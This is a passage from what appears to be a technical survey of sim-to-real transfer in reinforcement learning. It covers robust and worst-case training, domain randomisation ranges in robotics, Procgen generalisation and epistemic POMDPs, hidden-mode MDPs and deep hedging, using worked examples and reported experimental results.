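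$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

They prove that, as $N$ grows, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. With enough data, more than half of the fitted distribution's probability therefore lies in any given neighbourhood of the true parameters, however small. The factor of 100,000 from the five-parameter example would then fall below 2 in Chen and colleagues' bound.

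But these theorems don't establish how much data is enough, so they don't bound the gap for a recording of a given length. They also assume that some setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces reality exactly, and that every recorded transition has at least a minimum probability under every distribution the developer considers. Fickinger and colleagues show that a weaker version of the second assumption is enough for the estimate to converge in probability.

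The most demanding assumption about the data is that no other distribution over parameters gives the same transition probabilities as the true setting. This can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a single parameter $\xi$ is the probability that a long step succeeds, and its true value is 0.55. Any distribution with a mean of 0.55, however wide, also predicts success with probability 0.55 on each recorded step. All these distributions therefore have the same likelihood, which cannot distinguish a floor that is always moderately slippery from one that varies between episodes. The formula scores each transition separately, so it leaves out the evidence from successive steps on the same floor, which an agent with memory would use.

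Recordings can also miss the relevant situations. For example, recordings of a car that has only driven straight ahead provide little information about its steering. For such cases, Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the set of distributions that explain the recorded situations equally well. Without further assumptions, they cannot bound the size of this set, and distributions in it may lead to different policies in situations that the recordings don't include.

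### Training for the worst case

The factors $M$ and $1/\nu$ arise because training maximises an average. Minimax regret methods instead minimise the largest loss in any simulator. If some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, the trained policy does too, because its largest loss is the smallest possible. The guarantee no longer depends on how often training draws simulators that resemble reality.

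An older approach maximises the worst-case return instead. The standard theory of *robust MDPs* dates from 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. For each state and action, the developer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the planner solves

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for optimal values with an added minimum over the possible probabilities. A planner can solve it by repeated updates, as in an ordinary MDP, and the resulting policy needs no memory. If the sets contain the real probabilities, the policy earns at least $v(s)$ in reality.

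These advantages depend on taking the minimum separately for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. For a robot on an unseen floor, the planner can assume ice where slipping would do the most harm and a dry floor where good grip would. Every floor in the example is either dry or icy throughout, so the policy guards against environments that cannot occur. It also gains nothing from identifying the floor, because under rectangularity a slip in one place is no evidence about grip in another. If the developer required the same floor everywhere, the planner could no longer treat each state separately.

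Maximising the worst-case return can also produce a large sim-to-real gap. In the driving example without a sensor, the robust policy always drives slowly, even if only one condition in a million is icy, so it loses 0.8 per decision on every dry road.

Hu and colleagues study the policy with the smallest worst-case loss for systems of the form

$$x_{h+1} = Ax_h + Bu_h + w_h, \qquad y_h = Cx_h + z_h$$

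The agent chooses the control $u_h$ and sees only $y_h$, a noisy measurement of the hidden state $x_h$. Both $w_h$ and $z_h$ are random noise. The cost at each step is quadratic in the measurement and the control. Each simulator has its own matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Hu and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\delta_{\mathscr{E}} H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta_{\mathscr{E}}$ measures the complexity of the set of simulators. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this dependence on $H$.

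This result covers continuous parameters and noisy sensors without the factor $1/\nu$, but only for linear systems. The real system must also be stable without control, which rules out the earlier two-system example, where the deviation grows by 10% per step if the controller does nothing. Another condition ensures that old measurements lose their influence on the agent's estimate of the hidden state, much like filter stability. The comparison policy in the proof can therefore use only a short recent history. If it needed the full history, the complexity term could grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the bound would be no better than a constant loss per step.

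The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. This is harder than maximising an average, because the developer needs to know the best possible cost in each simulator and find the simulator where the current policy does worst. As with PAIRED, training against an adversary may not converge.

### When a safety limit holds only on average

Developers often want a policy to keep some expected cost, such as the number of collisions, below a fixed limit. The simplest way to include the limit in domain randomisation is to require the average cost over all simulators to stay below it. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical example of a policy trained this way that is still unsafe in reality. They point out that simulators have limited precision and that averaging over them can understate the real cost.

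An example with invented numbers shows why more accurate simulators may not solve this problem. A robot has to stop as close as possible to a line without crossing it, and it stays where it stops. If it stops over the line, it incurs a cost of 1 per step, which totals 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The expected total cost must not exceed 1. The robot overshoots the point it aims for by an unknown distance, which the simulators draw uniformly between 0 and 10 mm.

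If the robot aims 9 mm short of the line, it crosses the line in 10% of simulators. The average cost is 1, so the policy meets the limit. But if the real robot always overshoots by 9.5 mm, it crosses the line every time, and the cost is 10. Suppose a better simulator narrows the range of overshoots to between 0 and 0.1 mm. The robot learns to aim 0.09 mm short, and if the real overshoot is 0.095 mm, the cost is again 10. The simulators can be arbitrarily close to reality and still produce a policy whose real cost is ten times the limit. Memory doesn't help, because the robot stops only once.

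As and colleagues bound the difference between the real and simulated costs:

$$\text{real cost} \;\le\; \text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times \text{average prediction error}$$

The prediction error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations that arise when the policy runs in simulation. $L_C$ is an upper limit on how steeply the expected future cost changes with the state. In the stopping example, the cost jumps from 0 to 10 at the line, so there is no finite $L_C$ and the bound gives no guarantee. If the total cost instead rose steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 mm, $L_C$ would be 0.1 per millimetre. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an average prediction error of 1 mm could then add at most 9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 to the cost.

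Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost during training to allow for this error. The developer cannot compute the error without real data, so SPiDR estimates it using several simulators with different parameters. At each step, the simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the penalty is the variance of their predictions multiplied by a constant. If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, any policy that meets the limit with the penalty included also meets it in reality.

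According to As and colleagues, SPiDR met its safety limits on two real robots without further training. Its penalty makes the agent more cautious, and can keep it out of situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. They consider SPiDR more practical than robust methods, which typically require large changes to existing training software. Robust methods are also harder to use with safety limits, because the simulator with the lowest return may not be the one with the highest safety cost.

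### The assumption that reality is in the simulated set

Disagreement among simulators reveals only the errors that they don't share. If a developer randomises the masses and friction of a robot like ANYmal, but every simulator leaves out the springs between its motors and joints, the simulators may all make nearly the same wrong prediction. The penalty will then be small even though the real error is large. The constant that multiplies the variance can make up for this only if the real robot is close enough to the simulated ones.

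Chen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the real environment is a member of the simulated set. Fickinger and colleagues also assume this in their main theorems, but they give a separate bound for when it is false. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the real environment and the fitted simulator give to any event at the next step. A policy's gap in reality is then at most its gap in the fitted simulator plus $2H^2\Delta$. (The theorem gives $4H^2\Delta$, but its proof establishes the smaller number.)

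With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$, so this bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below $1/(2H)$. The simulator's probabilities therefore have to be correct to within 0.005 everywhere for an episode of 100 steps, and to within 0.0005 for 1,000 steps. The bound also treats the fitted simulator as if it redrew its parameters at every step. Domain randomisation usually draws them once per episode, which is equivalent only if the fitted distribution has no spread.

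If no parameter setting matches reality, more data does not remove the mismatch. The fitted distribution still converges to the best available match, so convergence does not show that the simulator is adequate. A developer can compare the simulator's predictions with new recordings. Large errors would show that $\Delta$ is large, but small errors would be inconclusive because $\Delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those that the real machine has never visited.

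## How much does wider coverage help in experiments, and when does it hurt?

A developer can broaden training by adding distinct scenarios of the same kind, such as more mazes from the same generator, or by widening the ranges from which the simulator draws parameters such as friction and motor delay. In experiments, adding scenarios has usually improved performance on new ones. Widening the ranges has helped only up to a point, because a policy that has to cope with very different conditions can become less precise in each.

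### More levels in Procgen

The best-known evidence on the number of scenarios comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside those sets. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 2 million steps per level for the smallest set and 2,000 for the largest.

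In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Test scores rose as the sets grew, but it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games the training score also rose once the set passed a certain size, even though the agent had less time for each level. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which learning on some levels helps the agent on others.

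In another experiment, every episode started at the same level and continued through a fixed sequence of levels, much as in the older Atari benchmark. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the levels then came in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

The gap persists in recent work, where sharper images closed only part of it. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), agents trained on 200 Procgen levels scored about 0.9 on those levels, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. With one network design, they scored about 0.3 lower on new levels when the game images measured 48 by 48 pixels, and 0.23 lower at 112 by 112. With another design, a clear gap remained at every resolution.

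*RLVE* (2025) extends the finding to language models trained with programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Although a single program can supply unlimited problems, scores on 50 unseen kinds of problem rose consistently as the number of programs grew. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests, which were outside its training, than one trained on the same number of problems of a single kind.

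### Why too few scenarios create hidden state

Procgen's games hide little from the agent. Their transitions are deterministic, and Cobbe and colleagues found that giving the agent earlier screens along with the current one made little difference. Even so, agents trained on few levels fail on new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) traces such failures to another kind of partial observability, in which the training levels are consistent with many possible environments and the agent cannot tell which one it is in.

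Their main example is a guessing game with images of clothing. The agent sees an image and picks a label. A wrong label gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again with the same image. The right label ends the episode. A deep Q-network learns to label its training images correctly on the first guess, but on new images its first guess is sometimes wrong. Since the policy is deterministic and the image has not changed, the agent then repeats the wrong label at every step.

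Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two variants. One guesses at random after a first error, and the other works through the labels from most to least likely. All three do equally well on the training images, but both variants do better than the original agent on new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data leave three possible labels for a new image, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a memoryless agent picks label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average when $y$ is correct. Its expected number of guesses is therefore

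$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

This is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$, which here gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The table compares four policies, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always pick the most likely label | Unlimited, because 30% of episodes never end |
| Pick each label with equal probability | 2.0 |
| Pick labels with probabilities 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 | 1.56 |
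| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.4 |

As in the earlier problem where an agent had to alternate between two actions, the best memoryless policy is random, and a policy with memory does better. But adding memory to the network would not be enough, because once the agent labels every training image correctly on the first attempt, it gets no more practice recovering from errors.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" refers to limits on what the agent knows. Let $P(M\mid D)$ be the probability that $M$ is the true environment, given the training data $D$. The epistemic POMDP is a latent MDP that draws each episode's environment from this distribution. If the prior behind $P(M\mid D)$ is correct, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ at test time equals its return in this fictitious problem:

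$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

In the guessing game, each $M$ is a rule for labelling every image, not a single image. The training data and the prior determine the set of environments, whereas in domain randomisation the developer chooses it. Each additional scenario can rule out some of the remaining environments, which explains why more levels help even if the agent sees everything on the screen. Standard training finds the best policy for the training scenarios and ignores any remaining uncertainty about the others.

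The best policy for new scenarios may not be optimal in any of the possible environments. In another example, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a map, which is always accurate, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every map in its training zoos, so the map works better there. If it can read only 80% of new maps, it should look through the windows in new zoos, even though a robot that could read every map would do better with the map. Once the robot has trained in enough zoos to read more than 95% of new maps, the map becomes the better choice.

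### Random choices where training leaves doubt

Ghosh and colleagues turned this analysis into an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies together:

1. It draws four random samples of the training levels, with replacement, so each sample leaves out some levels and may repeat others.
2. It trains one policy on each sample, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.
3. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, and then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1.

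For example, suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while another goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. The combined policy takes the highest probability for each action, 0.9 and 0.8, and rescales them to sum to 1, so it goes left with probability 0.53 and right with probability 0.47. If both policies go left with probability 0.99, so does the combined policy. It therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree. Ordinary methods of adding randomness ignore this uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that these methods can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

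LEEP was tested on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels and five runs per method. On new levels, it clearly outperformed the standard algorithm PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not decline in this way.

In Maze, four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so LEEP's benefit did not come only from having several policies. Ghosh and colleagues chose the four games because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores in them, so the improvement may be smaller in other games. They also acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the full range of possible environments.

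### Narrow, intermediate and wide parameter ranges

The evidence on range width comes mostly from robotics. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ranges used to train walking policies for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. The sets also covered some parameters not listed here.

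| | Narrow | Intermediate | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and masses, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 15 |
| Forward-speed error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The errors are root mean squares. Errors in sideways speed and turning rate were similar for all three sets.

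These figures almost certainly come from simulation. Cha and colleagues do not state where they measured them, but the unrounded error for the intermediate ranges, 0.2013 m/s, exactly matches one they report from MuJoCo. They trained the policies in a different simulator, Isaac Gym. The MuJoCo test used nominal parameters, which lie inside even the narrow ranges. The narrow policy may have done worst because it relied on details of how Isaac Gym computes motion and contact.

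The comparison shows that performance can peak at an intermediate width. It doesn't show where the peak lies or which parameter is responsible, because all the ranges in the table changed together. The exact errors are also uncertain. In another MuJoCo test with nominal parameters, robots trained with standard domain randomisation averaged 0.42 m/s on a command of 0.8 m/s. If the command was constant, the error was at least 0.38 m/s, nearly twice 0.201, so the two tests must have differed.

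Even a small amount of variation can help. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters. The other trained with the mass, inertia and motor response times multiplied by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored 440 on average and the randomised one scored 643.

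The spreads were large, at 176 and 232. If these are standard deviations across episodes and the scores are roughly normal, the randomised policy would do better in about three out of four comparisons between single episodes. With 1,000 episodes, random variation in the test conditions cannot explain the difference in means. But Haridevan and colleagues do not report how many training runs they compared, so random variation in training may have contributed to the difference.

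The test also favoured the randomised policy, because only it had trained on varying parameters. The test shows the benefit of matching training to deployment, but not how much randomisation reduces performance if the real drone has exactly the nominal parameters. The randomised agent scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but it also faced more varied conditions.

In four simulated control tasks, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents trained on one fixed setting. Their performance in tests with altered physics improved at first, but then became unstable or stopped improving.

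### Randomising torques instead of parameters

Wider parameter ranges cannot produce effects that the simulator's equations leave out, such as flexible joints in a simulator that treats them as rigid. Cha and colleagues' main contribution is a method for this problem, based on the fact that changing a parameter has the same effect on a robot's motion as adding a torque.

For example, a joint with inertia $I$ accelerates at a rate $a$ under a torque $\tau = Ia$. If the inertia is 20% higher, the equation becomes $1.2\,Ia = \tau$, which we can rewrite as

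$$I a = \tau - 0.2\,I a$$

The heavier joint therefore moves exactly like the nominal one with an extra torque of $-0.2\,Ia$. Every other parameter setting also corresponds to an extra torque that depends on the robot's state. Domain randomisation can produce only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow.

Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torques with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They never train this network but redraw its weights at random at the start of each episode, so the robot has to walk under a different unknown disturbance each time. The extra torque is at most 50 N·m per joint, and the network also applies forces of up to 80 N to the robot's body. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, which Cha and colleagues consider necessary for learning a proper gait. The policy includes a recurrent network, so it can use its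 history to adapt to the current disturbance.

The new method succeeded in 99.7% of 2,048 simulated episodes with parameters from the ranges used for standard domain randomisation, even though it had not trained on most of those parameter variations. Standard randomisation succeeded in 94.1%. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints, which neither method had encountered, the new method's policies averaged 0.36 m/s against a commanded 0.8 m/s, while those from standard randomisation made no progress.

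The real robot walked about equally well on the laboratory floor with either method. Cha and colleagues then fitted it with heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat. Across three training runs per method, the robot fell with every policy from standard randomisation and stayed upright with every policy from the new method. Three runs are few, but the results agree with the simulations.

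### Which factors matter for handling objects

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared individual factors in a study with more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. The policies were *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. For the results in the table below, they learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations per task, without reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates on the real robot in per cent. Each rate is based on 260 trials, or 520 for the cup task, and the last column is the unweighted average of the five rates.

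| Varied in training | Press bell | Place cup | Hammer block | Stack bowls | Pick up bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Clutter on the table | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
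| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Varying the table height and camera position in simulation helped most, although the table moved by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm. The real tests deliberately varied the lighting, background, clutter, objects and object positions, but not the camera position or table height. Varying these two in simulation probably helped because a real camera and table are never exactly where the simulator puts them. If the simulated table always has the same height, a policy can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed distance without estimating depth from the image, and will then miss when the real table is slightly higher or lower.

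The ranking depends on the ranges that Jin and colleagues chose. A wider range of lighting might have helped more, so the ranking does not show that geometry always matters more than appearance. A factor that helps little alone may still be useful in combination with others. Adding background variation to the two spatial factors gave an average of 34.2%, and varying all five factors gave the best result in every task.

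Jin and colleagues also compared redrawing a factor once per episode with redrawing it at every frame. Redrawing at every frame raised real-world success by 3 to 8 percentage points for camera position, 2 to 13 for backgrounds, and 0 to 2 for lighting, depending on the task. These policies act on the current image alone, so they cannot benefit from a factor that stays constant throughout an episode. The result may not hold for policies with memory, or for quantities such as friction that a single image does not show.

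A separate experiment added reinforcement learning in simulation after the imitation stage. Domain randomisation helped here too, raising the average success rate on the real robot from 33.4% to 42.8%, but Jin and colleagues did not separate the factors in this experiment.

### What extra width costs

A policy that trains on wider ranges often acts more cautiously. Suppose a joint is a distance $x$ from its target and the policy sends the command $kx$. The joint then moves by $bkx$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor, nominally 1. The simulators draw $b$ uniformly between $1-w$ and $1+w$, and the policy cannot observe it. The average squared distance left after one command is smallest at

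$$k = \frac{1}{1 + w^2/3}$$

The table shows the remaining error, as a share of the original distance, for a nominal motor and for one that is 50% stronger.

| Range of $b$ in training | $k$ | Error with a nominal motor | Error with a 50% stronger motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.997 | 0.3% | 50% |
| ±50% | 0.92 | 7.7% | 38% |
| ±90% | 0.79 | 21% | 18% |

Wider ranges lead to weaker commands, which reduce overshoot with a strong motor but leave the nominal motor short of its target. The nominal motor's error grows roughly with the square of the range's width, so a range of ±10% adds almost no error. An agent with memory can avoid much of this error by inferring $b$ from the first movement.

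*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes this trade-off between robustness and precision in real robots. A policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot, which matters most in tasks that need fast, accurate motion.

Broad training also makes optimisation harder. In Procgen, the smallest network that Cobbe and colleagues tried almost completely failed to train on the full variety of levels, while larger networks learned faster and generalised better. OpenAI's block-turning hand needed far more simulated experience with full randomisation than without it. Widening many randomisation ranges at once also makes it less likely that training will sample a simulator close to reality.

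### How developers choose the ranges

Developers at first set the ranges by hand, but by 2019 researchers were proposing ways to automate this. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues searched within fixed ranges for the settings where a policy's behavior differed most from its behavior in a reference simulator, then trained more on those settings. Chebotar and colleagues alternated between training in simulation and short runs on a real robot. After each round, they adjusted the distribution to make the simulated motions resemble the real ones.

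In the same year, OpenAI used *automatic domain randomisation* to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube:

1. Training starts in a single simulator, so every range has zero width.
2. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and draws the others as usual.
3. If average performance at that edge is above an upper threshold, the range widens there by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the range narrows.

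The best policy solved the cube in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. A separate program worked out the turns, and the policy only carried them out. The policy had also trained for several months, so we can't tell from its success how much the automatic ranges helped.

The algorithm widens a range whenever the policy performs well enough in simulation, whether or not the real robot varies that much. It can therefore spend training time on conditions that never occur and, like other curricula, bias the policy towards them. Later methods use more evidence about the real system. In Bayesian optimisation, the developer trains a policy on one distribution, tests it on the robot and uses the result to choose the next distribution. Offline domain randomisation uses recorded data instead of these repeated tests.

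For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics and motor behaviour as accurately as is practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain. If measurements put a delay between 7 and 9 ms, for example, there is little reason to train on delays from 0 to 15 ms. Linked parameters should also vary together. A body of fixed shape has an inertia proportional to its mass, so the simulator should not draw the two independently.

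The notes also recommend testing both at nominal parameters and at settings held out of training. Testing only at nominal parameters can favour precision over robustness. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained on the intermediate ranges had the lowest forward-speed error of the three sets, but they were the ones that fell on the gym mat.

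## What happens when conditions fall outside the training range or change midway?

A policy that did well in every simulated condition can still fail on the real machine. A parameter may fall outside its trained range, as when a robot trained with loads of up to 5 kg has to carry 8 kg. The real system may have an effect that the simulator cannot produce at any setting, such as springs in joints that the simulator treats as rigid. Or conditions may stay within the trained range but change during use, whereas training held them fixed for each episode.

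Wider training ranges help only with the heavy load. They cannot add springs to a joint that the simulator models as rigid. For that, the developer needs a better simulator or a substitute such as random torques. Wider ranges also don't help when a condition changes midway, because the agent has already trained on both the old and new conditions, but never on a change from one to the other.

Even good simulators often omit real-world effects. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences between physics engines that simulate the same rigid bodies, mainly because the engines model friction and contact differently. Simulators also often underestimate friction, so a policy can learn commands that are too weak to move the real robot.

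### A floor that freezes midway

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, whose sensor reads "grip" with probability 0.8 on a dry floor and 0.2 on ice, trained in a simulator that picked a floor at the start of each episode and never changed it. Each reading changes the odds of a dry floor by a factor of 4, and the best policy treats all readings as evidence about the same floor. After ten "grip" readings, the odds of a dry floor are $4^{10}$, or about a million to 1. If the floor then freezes, the odds return to even only once the new "slip" readings outnumber the new "grip" readings by ten. This takes about 17 readings on average, because one reading in five on ice is still "grip".

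Now suppose the floor in the simulator changed with probability 0.05 at each step. If the agent ends a step with probability $p$ that the floor is dry, it starts the next step with

$$0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,p$$

Before each new reading, the agent's probability of grip is never more than 0.95, however many "grip" readings came before. After a long run of "grip" readings, the probability is about 0.98 once the latest reading is included. One "slip" reading lowers it to 0.78 and a second in a row lowers it to 0.43, so the agent's estimate switches from grip to slip after two.

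The table shows how this depends on the chance of a change. In every row, the agent has just seen ten "grip" readings.

| Chance of a change per step | Probability of a dry floor | "Slip" readings in a row until ice is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 5 |
| 1% | 99.7% | 3 |
| 5% | 98.3% | 2 |
| 20% | 92.5% | 1 |

The number in the top row grows with the length of the episode. After 100 "grip" readings it would be 101, while the numbers in the other rows would stay the same. A developer therefore doesn't need to know the real rate of change precisely; using a nonzero rate in training matters much more.

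Allowing for change makes the agent less certain when nothing changes. On a floor that stays dry, two misleading "slip" readings in a row occur after about 30 steps on average, and an agent that allows for a 5% chance of change then wrongly estimates that ice is more likely than not, usually until the next "grip". The lower certainty can also change its actions. In the earlier driving example, driving slowly is better once the probability of ice exceeds 20%, and a single "slip" now raises it to 22%. On a road that never freezes, a car with this sensor would slow down needlessly on at least one step in five and lose 0.8 each time. A car trained on unchanging roads would avoid most of this loss, but if the road did freeze, it would drive fast on ice for about 17 steps and lose 3.2 on each.

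A simulator should redraw a parameter within episodes if the real parameter can change while the agent is relying on old evidence about it. If the simulator redraws the floor with probability 0.1 per step and both types are equally likely, the floor changes with probability 0.05 per step, because half the redraws pick the same type again. Redrawing at every step would be too often, since old readings would then be useless. Muratore and colleagues also mention redrawing when a particular event occurs, which they believed nobody had explored by 2021. For example, the simulator might redraw the friction whenever a robot steps from carpet onto tiles.

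A short memory gives some of the same protection because old readings drop out. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, for example, used only the last half second of history to adapt to parameters that changed about once per second.

### Models with hidden modes

In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang formalise hidden conditions that change during use as a *hidden-mode MDP*, which consists of several MDPs, called modes, with the same states and actions. The agent sees the state but not the mode. At each step, mode $m$ changes to mode $n$ with a fixed probability $X_{mn}$, whatever the agent does. In their lift example, the modes are the morning rush, the evening rush and the rest of the day, and the controller has to infer the current mode from where people call the lift. A latent MDP is the special case in which the mode never changes.

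Any hidden-mode MDP can be rewritten as a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair of mode and state, but the general form has more probabilities to learn. With $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, the numbers of parameters are

$$\text{hidden-mode: } N^2MK + M^2, \qquad \text{POMDP: } M^2N^2K$$

Choi and colleagues tested the hidden-mode and POMDP forms on a stretch of road where traffic from two directions has to share one lane. The problem has 8 states, 2 actions and 3 modes, which differ in how often cars arrive from each side, and the mode changes with probability 0.1. The hidden-mode form has 393 parameters, compared with 1,152 for the POMDP. The hidden-mode learner improved substantially faster as the data grew and needed much less computing time. It also handled problems with several hundred states, for which the POMDP learner did not finish in a reasonable time.

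These experiments measured the accuracy of the learned model, not the quality of a policy. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) later addressed how to find policies. The original model also assumes that the designer knows the number of modes and that the agent cannot influence them. A trader whose large orders unsettle the market would violate the second assumption.

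### Hedging with simulated prices

Financial markets have all three problems, and researchers have tested trading policies on them in some detail. A bank that sells a *call option* gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If the share rises, the bank owes money, so it *hedges* by holding some of the shares and adjusting the amount as the price moves. In *deep hedging*, which Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2019, a neural network learns these adjustments from simulated prices. The trades do not affect the simulated prices, so the hard part is inferring the state of the market.

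The original network receives the current market data and its own last position. This is enough if prices follow the Heston model, a standard Markov model in which volatility varies at random. *Deep Hedging under Rough Volatility* (Horvath, Teichmann and Žurič, 2021) compares it with a recurrent network under rough volatility, where every past shock keeps some influence. Both networks hedge a 30-day option with daily trading. The table gives the average squared hedging error. A lower $H$ means rougher volatility, and $H = 0.5$ would be the Markov case.

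| Market model | Original network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Rough, $H = 0.1$ | 1.16 | 0.83 |
| Rough, $H = 0.2$ | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Rough, $H = 0.3$ | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Rough, $H = 0.4$ | 0.36 | 0.22 or 0.24 |
| Heston | 0.20 | 0.16 |

(The paper gives two values for the recurrent network at $H = 0.4$.)

Each network was trained and tested on the same market model, so the experiment shows what the network's design can do but doesn't test how well a hedge transfers to another market. The benefit of memory is also less clear than it seems, because the recurrent network reduced the error by 28% at $H = 0.1$ but by at least a third at $H = 0.4$, where the past matters less. It also had a lower error under Heston, where it should not need memory. The results of longer training are better evidence that memory helps. At $H = 0.1$, the original network improved only from 1.16 to 1.12, while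 the recurrent network, which also received more data, improved from 0.83 to 0.63.

Memory could not remove the remaining error. In the simulated rough market, the share price can move by more than 30% between two daily trades, and no hedge based on past prices can be adjusted in time. Trading twice a day reduced the error to 0.46, but trading four times a day gave 0.52.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, tested hedging networks on prices that differ from those in training. They measured risk by the average loss in the worst outcomes. A network trained on Heston prices had a loss of 1.93 on ordinary Heston prices. An algorithm then altered the price paths to increase that loss as much as possible. The loss rose to 2.45 when the algorithm could shift prices by a typical maximum of 0.1 per path, and to 4.58 when that maximum was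 0.3. These are worst cases for one network, and real markets would not necessarily move in exactly those directions.

He and colleagues then trained networks on such altered paths. With only 5,000 training paths, the average loss on new Heston prices was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With 100,000 paths, both methods reached about 1.95. The pattern was nearly the same when the test market's parameters differed from those in training by up to 10%, so an error of that size did little harm to a network with plenty of data. The main benefit of the altered paths here was therefore less overfitting to a small sample.

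They also tested hedges on the real prices of five American shares from 9 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic crash. With prices scaled to start at 10, hedges from ordinary training with fixed parameters lost an average of 2.19 across the five shares. The average loss fell to 0.43 with randomised parameters, 0.40 with altered paths, and 0.37 with both. Either method helped on every share, but adding altered paths to randomised parameters made the result slightly worse on two of the five. All five shares went through the same crash, so their results are far from independent.

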